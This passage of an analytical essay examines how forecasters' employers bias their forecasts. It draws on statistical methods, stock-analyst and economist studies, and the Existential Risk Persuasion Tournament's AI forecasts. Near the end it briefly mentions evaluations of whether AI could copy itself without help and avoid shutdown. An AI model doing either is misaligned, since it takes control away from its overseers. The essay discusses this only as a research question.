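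The other is to give related questions less weight. In 2024 Metaculus compared AI bots with a team of professional forecasters and gave each question in a set of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions together count as 1.5 questions, and 64 count as about six. Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgement. The weights work well for obviously related questions, such as several about the same storm, but they don't correct for a cause that affects every question in the tournament.

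### Calibration curves and quantile ranges by group

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts a group's forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and plots how often the events in each bin happened. To show a lean towards faster or slower progress, the researcher first rewrites every question so that "yes" means faster progress, replacing p with 1 − p where needed. A curve that is below the diagonal throughout then shows that the group expected too much progress. An overconfident group with no lean has a curve above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Without the rewriting, a lean towards fast progress would push some points up and others down, so it might look like overconfidence or not show up.

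These curves need a lot of data. With 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, each point depends on ten outcomes. If the true frequency in a bin is 70%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 14 points, even when the outcomes are independent. A plot of 50 forecasters answering the same ten questions contains 500 forecasts but only ten outcomes, so it looks much more reliable than it is. Two groups' curves are also hard to compare directly, because lab staff and academics may have given 80% to different questions.

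For quantile forecasts, coverage has the same weakness. Even if a group's 25th-to-75th percentile ranges are well calibrated, there is about a 6% chance that six or fewer of 20 independent outcomes will fall inside them. Counting how many outcomes fall above the group's median shows the direction of the error more clearly, since half of them should. To average the size of the errors, the researcher needs a common scale, because a miss of 20 incidents and a miss of 20 percentage points aren't comparable. One option is to divide each error by the width of the whole panel's range for that question.

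### Skipped questions and late forecasts

The cancellation works only when both groups answer the same questions. Suppose everyone forecasts 0.5 on every question, but group A answers ten questions of which eight resolve "yes", and group B answers ten others of which four do. Their directional errors are −0.3 and +0.1, and the gap of 0.4 comes entirely from the groups answering different questions.

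Brier scores have this problem too, because some questions are easier than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b expects a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Forecasters can exploit this by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants to improve an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

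The simplest remedy is to use only the questions that both groups answered, as Metaculus did in its 2024 comparison. One of its bots ranked 40th among the bots but first in the head-to-head comparison with the professionals. The ranks differed partly because the bot had forecast 1% on a music award question that resolved "yes" and that the professionals had not answered.

When many forecasters each answer only some of the questions, the set they all answered may be too small, and the analysis can use a question effect instead. ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks AI forecasters, estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts the Brier score for it, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score on the question. Neither method helps if people skip questions for reasons connected to the answer.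 Lab staff might avoid questions about their employer's next model because they know too much, and the forecasts most likely to show bias or inside knowledge would then be missing.

Differences in forecast dates cause a similar problem. If lab staff answer in January and academics in October, the academics have nine more months of news. Suppose the lab staff gave a benchmark record a 0.40 chance when the crowd said 0.35, and the academics gave it 0.10 when the crowd said 0.12. The raw gap is 0.30, but subtracting the crowd's same-day forecast gives leans of +0.05 and −0.02. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment to Brier scores, using the median of the preceding 11 forecasts as the crowd forecast. A comparison of employers needs a balanced crowd, because if most members work at labs, subtracting the crowd's forecast also subtracts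 the lab lean.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) averages scores over every day that a question is open, and gives latecomers the median score for the days they missed. That is fair in a contest, but it would shrink the difference between the groups' scores if one group tended to arrive late. A survey that collects everyone's answers in the same week or two avoids this problem.

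### Many tests and repeated looks

Comparing the three pairs of groups on capability, incident and policy questions, for both accuracy and direction, takes 18 tests. If the groups don't differ and the tests are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one test comes out significant at the 5% level. LEAP ran 408 tests on its subgroups, and chance alone would produce about 20 significant results among that many.

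The standard corrections for multiple comparisons are easy to apply. Holm's method sorts the 18 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/18 and the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison, including those the analyst might not have planned to report. Correction raises the number of questions needed, from 190 to about 350 in the earlier example at Holm's first threshold, so it makes sense to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

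AI questions also resolve a few at a time, so an analyst may be tempted to rerun the test whenever new results come in. An analyst who does this at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-alarm rate of about 19% instead of 5%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives an interval for the average difference in scores that stays valid however often the analyst looks. Unlike the widely used Diebold-Mariano test, it doesn't assume that the world stays the same over time, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. Forecasts filed a year ahead need an extended version, because the basic one assumes that each forecast is made after the previous outcome is known.

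Choe and Ramdas tried their method on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were better on average, but the interval showed this only after about 10,000 games.

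## Forecasts compared by employer in finance and government

Stock analysts produce far more resolved forecasts than AI forecasters do. Thousands of listed companies report their earnings every year, several analysts may forecast each figure, and databases record who employed them. Since the 1990s, researchers have used these records to study a conflict of interest at investment banks. A bank earns fees from underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares to investors, and also employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy those shares. Both the company's managers and the bankers who hope to keep its business want favourable reports.

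### Two analysts, one company

*Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) starts from 2,400 sales of new shares by listed US companies between 1989 and 1994. It pairs each forecast by an analyst at the lead underwriter with one for the same company by an analyst at a bank that hadn't underwritten its shares. Paired forecasts were at most 60 days apart, or a year apart for long-term growth, which analysts forecast less often.

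| Average before the share sale | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings this year, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% | 775 |
| Earnings next year, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% | 745 |
| Five-year earnings growth rate | 21.29% | 20.73% | 467 |
| Recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 | 436 |

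The lead underwriters' earnings forecasts were practically the same as the others'. The growth forecasts differed by 0.56 percentage points, which is small and only marginally significant on average. But under 1% of the lead underwriters' recommendations were to sell, compared with about 6% of the others'.

The gap was therefore largest where outcomes are hardest to check. Companies publish their earnings every year, but a growth forecast takes five years to resolve, and a recommendation often has no time horizon. Lin and McNichols suggest that analysts may risk less by exaggerating when investors can't easily detect it. If AI forecasters behave the same way, their forecasts that resolve within a year will be less biased than their forecasts for 2050, so finding no bias in the short-term forecasts won't rule it out in the long-term ones.

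Matching by company made a big difference. Lin and McNichols mention an earlier study by Dechow and colleagues that didn't match and found a gap of four points in growth forecasts, about seven times the matched gap. They suspect that underwriters' analysts cover more small companies, which tend to grow faster. If so, the groups were answering different questions, which may have accounted for most of the apparent bias in the earlier study.

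The pairs don't show why the recommendations differed. Analysts may flatter companies to win business, or companies may choose banks whose analysts already like them. Either would produce the pattern seen around share sales. Three years before a sale, the lead underwriter's analysts were already more favourable by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The gap grew to about 0.5 in the year before the sale and the six months after it, then fell back to about 0.2.

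### One bank, clients and non-clients

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared analysts' recommendations with how the shares later performed. Among 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, they found 214 "buy" recommendations made within a year. Over the next twelve months, shares recommended by the company's own underwriter did 5.3% worse than those of similar-sized companies, while shares recommended by other banks did 13.1% better.

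The 18.4-point gap is large but imprecise. The reported test statistic implies a 95% range of roughly 3 to 34 points, assuming the shares' returns were independent. All of these companies went public in the same two years, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Michaely and Womack also compared each bank with itself. Fourteen banks had recommended both companies they had underwritten and companies they hadn't, and for 12 of the 14 the non-clients did better. If being a client made no difference, non-clients would do better at 12 or more of the 14 banks less than 1% of the time. The comparison is valuable because a bank with poor or generally optimistic analysts would do equally badly on both kinds of company. It doesn't show whether the analysts were insincere. An analyst who has spent months helping to bring a company to market may honestly overrate it, and the company may have chosen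 that bank because its analyst was already enthusiastic about it.

Lin and McNichols found no such difference in later returns. They studied companies that were already listed and counted returns only while a recommendation was in force. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* supports the finding of bias, using a comparison similar to the one within individual banks. It found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about their banks' clients than about other companies, in both their earnings forecasts and their recommendations. No single country accounted for the result.

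### Where the expected bias was missing or reversed

In American data, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts gave more positive recommendations than unaffiliated ones but more pessimistic earnings forecasts. The analysts with the most positive recommendations also had the most negative forecasts, so optimism alone can't explain both. A better explanation is that managers want a "buy" rating and earnings that beat the forecast. A low forecast shortly before the announcement is easier to beat.

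The same motive can bias two forecasts about one company in opposite directions. Predicting the direction of a bias therefore requires considering what the employer gains from each forecast. For example, an AI lab might benefit from high expectations of AI in general but modest expectations of its next model, which that model can then exceed.

A study summarised by CXO Advisory covered 3,000 analysts at 163 firms from 1994 to 2003 and used each firm's sources of revenue to measure its conflicts of interest. Those conflicts were not systematically related to bias in quarterly earnings forecasts. But firms that relied more on brokerage revenue, which comes from commissions on clients' trades, issued higher long-term forecasts. This matches the contrast between short and long horizons in Lin and McNichols.

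*Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?* (Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, 2006) compared analysts' optimism by how their firms paid for research. Analysts at firms that funded research through underwriting and trading were less optimistic than analysts at brokerages that did no underwriting. This was especially true of analysts at the biggest underwriters.

This result and the studies of underwriters can both be true, because they depend on different comparisons. Suppose that brokerage analysts overrate every company by 5 points, while bank analysts overrate their bank's clients by 3 points and other companies by 1. Lin and McNichols drew their comparison group from other investment banks, so they would have found that analysts were 2 points more optimistic about their own bank's clients. Comparing banks with brokerages would have shown that bank analysts were at least 2 points less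 optimistic.

The choice of comparison group mattered in the Global Settlement of 2003, in which ten large firms agreed to distribute independent research alongside their own. The settlement counted firms without investment banking as independent, according to *HBS Research Shows Wall Street Settlement Flawed*, an article in The Harbus, Harvard Business School's student newspaper. This included brokerages, whose analysts had been more optimistic. The Harvard researchers had expected their findings to support the prosecutors.

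Groysberg, Healy and Chapman (2008), in *Buy-Side vs. Sell-Side Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found that fund managers' in-house analysts made more optimistic and less accurate forecasts than bank and brokerage analysts between 1997 and 2004. This is surprising because in-house analysts write for colleagues and have no underwriting clients to please. Part of the explanation seems to be that their employer kept more of its poor performers. But that employer was a single unnamed firm, according to Advisor.ca's *Sell-side analysts more accurate than buy-side*, and its habits may not be typical of fund managers.

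### Careers and changes in the rules

If optimism helps analysts' careers, they have a reason to lean towards it even when no banker pressures them. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used records of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They looked at who moved into or out of the ten or so most prestigious houses and how often each analyst's earnings forecasts had been above the consensus.

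The most accurate tenth of analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a higher-status house. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 3% of experienced analysts at lower-status houses moved up in a given year, so the 90% increase amounts to roughly 2.5 percentage points.

Hong and Kubik had no data on analysts' pay, and optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers liked, such as a talent for winning clients. They also report that brokerages judged analysts less on accuracy and more on optimism when the analysts covered companies the brokerage had underwritten, but both results are significant only at the 10% level.

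A change in the rules can give better evidence of causation, because the same people forecast under different incentives before and after the change. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) cite a study by Corwin and colleagues in which analysts at the banks penalised in the Global Settlement became less optimistic afterwards. But they point out that so many regulations and market conditions changed at that time that nobody can isolate the effect of analysts' involvement in underwriting. They studied the JOBS Act of April 2012 instead, because fewer other things changed with it.

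Rules that weaken one of a forecaster's ties may strengthen another. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might one day hire them. When a bank was a possible future employer, the analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, which would let the bank beat the last forecast. They didn't do this for banks unlikely to hire them, and the pattern was stronger after the settlement.

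Ties that forecasters hope to form may also bias the comparison group. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) counts pressure to win business from potential clients, as well as current ones, as a conflict of interest. An "unaffiliated" analyst whose bank wants a company's business may be biased in the same direction as the underwriter's analyst, which would shrink the measured gap between them. Similarly, professors who hope to join an AI lab could shrink the measured gap between academics and lab staff.

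### Economists who want to be noticed

The Blue Chip survey has polled business economists since 1976. It now publishes monthly forecasts from more than 50 analysts at manufacturers, banks, insurers and brokerages, according to Wolters Kluwer's *U.S. Economy Forecast* (2026). The analysts all forecast the same figures, such as growth in US gross domestic product (GDP).

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers value publicity as well as accuracy. Every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but some customers choose whoever did best last time. A simplified version shows why forecasters then make different forecasts. Suppose growth has a 60% chance of being average, 20% of being high and 20% of being low, and 20 forecasters compete for publicity worth 1, shared equally among those who are right.

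If all 20 say "average", each expects 0.6/20 = 0.03. Someone who switches to "high" expects 0.2, because she would have the publicity to herself if she were right. Forecasters keep switching until 12 say "average", 4 say "high" and 4 say "low", when each expects 0.05 and nobody gains by switching. The share of forecasters making each forecast then matches its true probability, although all 20 believe the same thing.

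Laster and colleagues tested the idea on twenty years of Blue Chip forecasts of US output. The consensus was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. How far they strayed varied by their employer's industry in a way that fitted the model, though the researchers couldn't observe what each forecaster privately believed.

This kind of bias pushes members of the same group in opposite directions. The four "high" forecasts and the four "low" ones cancel out in the average, so a researcher who measured only directional error would miss the bias. To detect it, the researcher has to compare how far each group's members stray from the consensus. For AI, that would mean checking whether people whose employers benefit from media attention make more extreme forecasts in either direction.

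### Forecasts by public institutions

Governments have a motive to forecast strong growth, since it makes their budgets look affordable. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and they were more over-optimistic in booms. Chile, where independent experts supply some of the key estimates, avoided the bias. Each government forecast its own economy, so its errors include the effects of unexpected events there. Comparing many countries reduces this problem, but a worldwide recession makes most governments look over-optimistic at once.

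Some official forecasters lean towards optimism without an obvious financial or political motive. Weil (2015), in *For the Federal Reserve, the Economic Glass Is Half Full*, reported that US central bank officials tended to err on the high side compared with private economists. Stock analysts who start with high forecasts and lower them as the date approaches are usually suspected of trying to please managers. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* found the same pattern in GDP growth forecasts by people affiliated with the Federal Reserve, despite their strong incentives to be unbiased. Anyone who finds this pattern among AI lab employees should therefore check whether forecasters without a stake in AI show it too.

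A forecaster may also bias her forecasts deliberately because errors in one direction are worse for her. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* proposes this as a simpler explanation than strategic behaviour. If overestimating tax revenue by a given amount is three times as bad for an official as underestimating it, her best forecast is her 25th percentile. She will then be too low three times out of four even though she is reasoning well. Standard tests for bias can't distinguish her from an irrational forecaster, and the paper shows that the tests become unreliable when one direction of error is even slightly worse than the other.

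Many published biases also fail to hold up on new data. Eva and Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argue that a real bias should make later forecast errors predictable. Earlier researchers' regressions often failed this test, but the average bias in interest-rate forecasts passed it. A bias found in forecasts on one year's AI questions needs the same test on a later year's questions.

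### Which of these conditions AI forecasting meets

The studies that detected employer bias relied on several features of their data, and AI forecasting has only some of them.

| Condition | Finance and economics | AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals forecast the same target | Analysts covering one company | Met in panels that give everyone the same questions |
| Outcomes that anyone can check | Earnings, share prices, GDP | Met for many short-run questions |
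| Repeated forecasts of one quantity | Decades of quarterly or yearly figures | Partly met |
| Many separate outcomes | Thousands of companies | Mostly lacking |
| Many employers of each type | 619 brokerage houses in one study | Lacking for labs |
| Rule changes that alter incentives | Global Settlement, JOBS Act | Lacking |

A company reports earnings for as long as it exists, so analysts can forecast them repeatedly. Forecasters have less time to make repeated forecasts on an AI benchmark, because models can reach the top of it within a few years and researchers then move to a harder one. Counts of incidents could be forecast for longer if the people compiling them keep the same definitions.

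The shortage of separate outcomes is harder to fix. A recession hurts most companies, but some still do well, and each analyst covers several companies. AI forecasts can be scored against far fewer outcomes, and many of those depend on the same period of rapid progress.

Few companies train frontier models, so an apparent bias among lab employees could come from the culture of one or two firms, as may have happened with the fund manager's analysts. Lab employees can forecast both their employer's results and its rivals', which allows a comparison like the one between clients and non-clients, but inside knowledge makes the results harder to interpret.

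Forecasts in finance also serve a different purpose from answers to a research survey. A "buy" recommendation helps a bank sell shares, and a bold growth forecast can get an economist's employer into the newspapers. Survey answers do neither, so employer bias may be weaker in panels such as LEAP than in the predictions that lab leaders and campaigners make in public.

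## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a comparison like those of the stock analysts, but much smaller. Generalists and specialists answered the same questions, and some of the outcomes are now known. But the organisers grouped people by expertise, so we can learn only a little from the results about employers and funders.

### How the tournament worked

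The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of the institute's own summaries swap the two numbers. This must be a mistake, because the full report lists 80 experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

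The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an outside analysis that uses the forecasts, counts 59. The institute presumably counts each date as a separate question, since participants often had to forecast the same thing for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in groups with other superforecasters and experts in groups with other experts, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Members debated and revised their own forecasts throughout. After the merger, an expert's forecast might partly reflect a superforecaster's arguments, so anyone comparing the groups should start with the forecasts people made alone. This may matter little in practice, because *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg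 and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve soon. For the long-run questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, as Karger and colleagues had proposed. They also offered prizes for good written arguments. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for experts on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

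### The AI questions

The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 include four measures of AI progress, for which the Forecasting Research Institute gives each group's forecasts.

MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth measure was the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

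| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Although all four things happened, 100% is the wrong standard for these averages. A forecaster who gives a range for a benchmark score assigns almost no probability to any exact score, so the figures presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached, or of a gold medal by the year it came. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, because some results would land near the top of her range and others near the bottom.

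The experts' shortfall was about 25 points and the superforecasters' was about 40. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 4% chance of averaging 24.6% or less, as the experts did, and about a 0.1% chance of averaging 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, though, because better language models helped with all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the chances rise to about 25% and 10%. Both groups clearly expected too little progress between 2022 and 2025, but that is weak evidence that either would do so again.

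The experts were nearer the truth on all four measures, and one explanation is that they knew more about AI. The climate questions suggest that experts may also tend to predict faster technological progress than superforecasters do. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

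In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI, which progressed faster than either group expected, but less accurate on climate technology, which progressed more slowly. People who work on a technology may expect more from it, perhaps because they already believed in it when they chose the work, or because they came to believe in it once their careers depended on it.

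This matters for any test of bias, because an AI expert whose financial interests led him to exaggerate progress would have come closer to the truth in these years, and his score would have looked like evidence of insight. The two sets of questions had different experts, and only nine people in the tournament specialised in climate, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, the AI results alone don't show that experts have better judgement about AI, or that their interests don't affect it.

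### Level scores and a trend line

The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

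The groups' similar overall scores are consistent with the gap on AI, because the overall score also covers topics such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and an advantage on one topic can cancel a disadvantage on another. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would miss that one group expected considerably more from AI. The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't show that the groups are equally skilled, since a test on 38 questions, many of them related, could easily miss a moderate difference.

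Two simple methods, forecasting no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical participant. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that continued to change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat the trend forecast.

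The trend line could be useful for comparing employers because, unlike academics' forecasts, it can't be influenced by the forecaster's salary or reputation. It gives a common reference point, which could show, for example, that lab staff forecast more progress than past data imply and academics forecast less. The researcher should choose which data to extend, and over how many years, before seeing the forecasts. A forecast that departs from the trend isn't necessarily wrong, since trends sometimes break.

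### Who the experts were

The organisers sought applicants for the expert group by contacting academic departments, university and company research labs, and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. The group included AI researchers from industrial and academic labs, graduate students in synthetic biology, and staff of think tanks that study existential risk.

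That puts all three affiliation groups from the earlier sections into one category. A researcher at an AI company, a professor of machine learning and a think-tank analyst whose salary comes from a safety donor could all count as AI experts. If their forecasts leaned in opposite directions, those leans would cancel in the experts' average. The superforecasters don't fit any of the three groups, because the organisers chose them for their past accuracy and they could have had any employer.

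The word "expert" covers different people in different parts of the results. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. It counts everyone who wasn't a superforecaster as an expert, including specialists in risks other than AI. A biologist would therefore be an expert here, but not a domain expert on MATH. Experts put the cost of the most expensive AI training run at $60 million, which matched Epoch's figure, while superforecasters put it at $35 million. Both groups expected spending to grow by less than 20% a year, whereas Epoch's range was 34% to 91%.

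The organisers did record some ties to effective altruism. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent over 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. The experts therefore differed from the superforecasters in their knowledge, their social circle and probably their sources of income. If the experts leaned towards fast AI progress or high risk, we can't tell from the two groups' averages which of these differences was responsible.

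A re-analysis of the tournament's raw data, which the institute has released, could get a little further. Comparing the roughly 34 experts (42% of 80) who had attended a meetup with the other 46 would remove some of the difference in expertise, if the comparison also accounted for each person's field. But attending a meetup is a poor measure of financial dependence. A lab engineer might go out of curiosity, and someone whose whole salary comes from a safety donor might never have gone. A comparison by employer would require coding the applicants' work histories by the rules described earlier.

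Splitting the 32 AI experts evenly into lab, academic and philanthropic groups would leave only 10 or 11 in each. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If AI experts dropped out at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 of them finished, or about five per group. The same commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on an unusual project were also unusually open to ideas such as AI ending the world. Nobody has tested this, but with half of the experts gone, those who stayed may not resemble those who left.

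### From short-run scores to long-run risk

The organisers hoped that people's scores on short-run questions would help decide whose long-run estimates to trust. The long-run estimates differed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%.

When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, no position on long-run risk was consistently associated with better scores. The near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and risk estimates rule out a strong, simple relationship in which most of the people who scored well in 2025 were worried about extinction, or most were not. With 169 people, chance alone rarely produces a correlation beyond about 0.15 in either direction, so a strong link would probably have shown up.

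Skill and risk estimates could still be moderately correlated. Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.25, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. A correlation that small could be mistaken for no correlation. The accuracy score also mixes topics, so it includes a forecaster's error on the price of hydrogen, which probably has little to do with her judgement of AI.

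A bigger problem is that participants who disagreed about 2100 didn't disagree much about the next few years. The tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement between those most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups give the same forecasts, they will get the same scores whatever happens, so resolving those questions can't show which group is right about 2100.

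People agreed about 2025 but disagreed widely about 2100. In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues note that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when there is little danger that an outcome will embarrass them. The stock analysts also differed most where outcomes were hardest to check.

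But the same pattern could have an innocent explanation. Many people who worry about AI think the danger will come only when AI systems become much more capable than humans. Someone with that view has no reason to forecast disaster, or even very unusual benchmark scores, within three years, so she should agree with her critics about the near future even if they disagree about the distant future. The sceptics' long-run estimates are also just as unlikely to embarrass them, because most of the forecasters will have retired before anyone can check a forecast of 0.38% for 2100.

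The organisers also judged long-run forecasts by how well each forecaster predicted the other participants' answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who did this well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues add that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. I don't think this shows that the lower estimates are better. A forecaster who assumes that others share her view will predict the median well if her view is close to it and badly if she puts the risk at 25%, even if 25% is correct.

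How a question is asked can also change the answer enormously. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but a much smaller effect could still exceed the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%. Both groups saw the same wording, so wording alone doesn't explain why they differed, but its possible effect makes the absolute levels of their estimates harder to trust.

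### What 2030 could add

Three years may be too short to reveal a difference in accuracy between worried and unworried forecasters. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and eventually 2050. If the two groups predict different outcomes for 2030, their scores can diverge then.

One question in the tournament asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the Brier scores will be 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters, a difference of 0.15. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0081 and 0.0001, a difference of 0.008. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts about 19 times as strongly as a "no" would favour the superforecasters, but it would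 be a single outcome that depends on how Bostrom uses a disputed term.

Other questions for 2030 will separate the groups less. Both groups expected about two declarations of a public health emergency with at least 10,000 deaths, so that question will not favor either. The risk questions have a different flaw, which is that nobody could score the forecasts if humans went extinct. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction by 2030.

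Questions about work and the economy, such as labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of US GDP, look more promising because they measure AI's effects outside the laboratory, although many other things also affect these figures. The most useful result would probably be that the people who did well on AI questions resolved by 2025 also do well on the 2030 ones. Their accuracy would then be more likely to be skill than luck, and it would be worth asking what they think about 2100.

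### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

A follow-up project gives a rough idea of how much might be settled by 2030. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, half of them sceptical and half concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", here meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

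| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

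The two groups agreed that AI would exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant thinking tasks this century. Their median estimates for severe harm over the next thousand years were also fairly close. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and how quickly. This is why many short-run questions, such as how fast AI capabilities improve or how much AI affects the economy, weren't strong cruxes. A sceptic could accept rapid progress on benchmarks and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe.

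A crux also has limited power for a mathematical reason. A person's current estimate has to equal the weighted average of the estimates she would hold after each answer. The project gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, her estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, her estimate would rise to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

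The event would reassure her a great deal, but she doesn't expect it. The likelier answer moves her by less than five points.

One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said such a finding would worry them, since they put more weight on demonstrations than on theory. Concerned participants said years of progress without such a finding would reassure them. The project estimated that learning the answer would reduce the median pair of participants' disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a drop of about 5%.

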